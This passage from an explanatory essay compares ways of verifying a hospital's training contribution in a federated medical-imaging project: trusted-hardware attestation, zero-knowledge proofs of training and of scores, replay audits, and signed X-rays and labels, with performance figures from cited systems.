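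The auditor also has to trust the firmware, the built-in software that controls the chip, so the members need a list of acceptable versions with an expiry date for each. Researchers have published many weaknesses in trusted hardware, including some that can leak its keys. With a leaked key, Hospital C could sign a statement about training that never took place. As with a broken signature scheme, the log shows which statements predate the discovery of the weakness.

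Finally, the machine stands in Hospital C's own building, and both Atlas and the system of Chantasantitam and colleagues leave physical attacks out of scope, such as a technician attaching a device to the wires between the processor and its memory. The members could place all eight machines in a data centre that none of them controls, but Hospital C would then have to send its encrypted scans there. Sealing the machines and inspecting them unannounced may be easier.

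### Proving every training step

A zero-knowledge proof works on any hardware. Hospital C commits to the starting weights, the scans and labels, the settings and the new weights. It then proves that the agreed training procedure turns the committed inputs into the committed output. The verifier learns nothing about the scans except that this is true.

The proof relies on the fact that two different polynomials of degree $d$ agree at no more than $d$ points. For example, the straight lines $3x + 2$ and $2x + 5$ agree only at $x = 3$. The prover expresses the numbers in the computation as polynomials, so a wrong number produces a different polynomial. The verifier compares the two sides of an equation at a random point. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a system with about $2^{254}$ possible points, so a false claim has practically no chance of passing.

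Most of the computation in a neural network is long sums of products. To check a sum of $2^{27}$ terms, about 134 million, the prover and verifier go through 27 short rounds, each halving the number of terms. For other functions, the prover shows that each input-output pair appears in a public table of correct values. The verifier need not be present, because the prover can derive the random points by hashing everything it has committed to so far. The proof is then a file that anyone can check later, and the log needs to store only its digest.

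Each training step runs examples through the model, works back through the layers to find how every weight should change, and then changes the weights. The prover has to account for every number in this calculation. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one step for a model with 7 billion weights takes about 2.9 TB of memory in total, and fits on one graphics card only because the software handles one layer at a time. Graphics cards are built for numbers of 8 or 16 bits, but many proof systems calculate with numbers of about 256 bits. The prover has to repeat all of this for every step because the weights change each time. Software can merge the proofs of many steps into one, which makes checking easier but doesn't remove the prover's work on each step.

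Liao and colleagues proved single steps for models with 3 to 13 billion weights. They used LoRA, a common kind of fine-tuning that leaves the main weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. With one training example per step, each proof took 122 to 249 seconds, and the commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds. In November 2026, Xia and colleagues published new measurements of the same software, now called VeriLoRA. The length of the training example, in tokens (words or parts of words), made a large difference:

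| Model | Length of example | Time to prove one step | Time to check the proof | Slowdown compared with the plain step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | 64 tokens | 38 s | 12 s | 5,000 times |
| 7 billion weights | 2,048 tokens | 253 s | 40 s | 11,100 times |
| 13 billion weights | 64 tokens | 45 s | 13 s | Not measured |
| 13 billion weights | 2,048 tokens | 327 s | 47 s | Not measured |

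Xia and colleagues also list *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), which reports 17 to 31 seconds per step but not the size of its model.

The hospitals train all 100 million weights, so the LoRA figures don't apply to them. Kaizen, a 2024 system, is a closer comparison. It took 882 seconds to prove one full training step for an image model with 10 million weights. At that speed, Hospital C would need about six days to prove the 600 steps of one round, which take about two minutes to train, and more than three years to prove all 200 rounds. These estimates don't account for Hospital C's model being ten times larger.

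Xia and colleagues suggest committing to the results during training and proving only a random sample of steps afterwards. Proving six of the 600 steps would take about an hour and a half at Kaizen's speed. Hospital C would have roughly the same chance of passing off a false step undetected as if an auditor replayed 1 percent of the steps, but no auditor would need to see a scan.

Existing provers first convert the model's values to whole numbers or a fixed number of decimals, so the proof covers a slightly different model from the one in the weights file. Someone has to confirm that the converted model came from that file. The software can also have faults that checking the mathematics would not reveal. Xia and colleagues tested a version of zkLLM, which proves a model's answers rather than its training, and found that someone could change the weights and the proof would still pass.

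### Proving only a score

An auditor can check how good a model is without a proof of its training. In October, *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposed proving only that a committed model reaches a stated score. The auditor decides how to score the model, and the developer commits to the weights. The auditor then reveals the test texts, so the developer cannot train the committed model on them. The developer runs the model on these texts and proves the result. The proof takes the same amount of work however many steps the model was trained for.

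Liang and colleagues estimated the time for a proof by measuring the separate operations on artificial numbers and adding up the times for a single text of 512 tokens. The estimates were 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking took less than half a second. If the times for several texts also add up, proving the results of a test with 1,000 texts would take more than 11 hours for the smaller models.

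Liang and colleagues call this a proof of training, but it would be just as valid for a model copied from a competitor. If the clinic's 5,000 scans improved Hospital C's update, they would only make the test easier to pass. The hospitals also have little use for such a proof in normal rounds, because the server has Hospital C's weights and can test them on 1,000 X-rays in ten seconds. It would be more useful with secure aggregation, where only Hospital C sees its update, or for a developer that keeps its weights secret from an inspector.

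*Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) describes another way to audit secret data. Several computers work together on data that none of them can read alone. Anyone who gets an answer from the model also gets a short receipt tied to the training data, the model and the answer. The patient with the missed pneumonia could use this receipt months later to request an audit, and the hospitals could not substitute different data in that audit. At least one of the computers doing the audit must be run honestly.

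### Four kinds of evidence

| Evidence | What it shows | Whom one must trust | Who sees the private data | Cost | Largest model demonstrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed self-report | Who claimed what, and when | The party that signed | Nobody else | Less than a second | No practical limit |
| Replay | The repeated steps lead to the recorded weights | The auditor | The auditor | The repeated share of the training, plus stored checkpoints | 14 billion weights |
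| Attestation | Approved software turned these inputs into these weights | The chip makers, their firmware and whoever holds the machine | Nobody else | Under 8 percent more time, plus the cost of protected mode | 8 billion weights, with LoRA |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training | The agreed steps turn the committed inputs into the committed weights | The cryptography and the proof software | Nobody else | 5,000 to 11,000 times the training step | 13 billion weights, single steps with LoRA |

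Attestation in every round with an occasional replay is probably the best combination for the hospitals. The replay does not depend on the chip makers, so it could expose a hospital that had broken into its own hardware.

### Whether the data are true

Like a replay check, attestation and zero-knowledge proofs would accept entry 1,074 despite its wrong labels. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* gives a simpler example, in which a trusted program can show that it fetched a weather report from a particular website, but not that the report is correct. Similarly, a proof that Hospital C used a certain file does not show that the file contains X-rays of real patients, that those patients gave lawful consent, or that the labels are right.

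Signing data where they originate can help with the first of these questions. Spoczynski and colleagues note that C2PA's standard for signed statements about an image's origin first became popular in digital photography and journalism. An X-ray machine could sign each image when it takes it, using a key installed by the manufacturer, and the training program could reject images without a valid signature. If the program ran in a trusted execution environment, nobody outside the hospital would need to see the images. But Hospital C has to remove the patient's name and rescale the image before training, which changes the file and invalidates the signature. An attested program would have to make these changes and record the digests of both versions.

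The machine would also sign an X-ray of a test dummy, or ten X-rays of the same patient. Its signature can't cover the diagnosis, which comes later. Radiologists could each use a personal key to sign a statement containing the image's digest and the label. The training program could then require signatures from two different radiologists for every new scan. With this rule, Hospital C could not have trained on scans that only one radiologist had signed, whatever it wrote in entry 1,074. But a radiologist could still sign without looking at the scan, or lend a colleague the key.

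The remaining checks require a visit to the hospital. The auditor can draw scans at random from the committed set, find the patients in the hospital's records and have an independent radiologist reread the images. If 500 of the 30,000 scans have the wrong label, the auditor would need to check about 180 for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one error. If all the errors are among 3,000 scans logged as coming from a new machine, checking 17 of those gives the same chance. During the same visit, the auditor can inspect the seals on the training machine.

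Consent is harder to check. A signed form shows that a patient agreed to something, but not whether the hospital explained it properly or whether the law allows this use. The auditor can read the form, compare its date with the date of training, and ask some of the patients what they agreed to.
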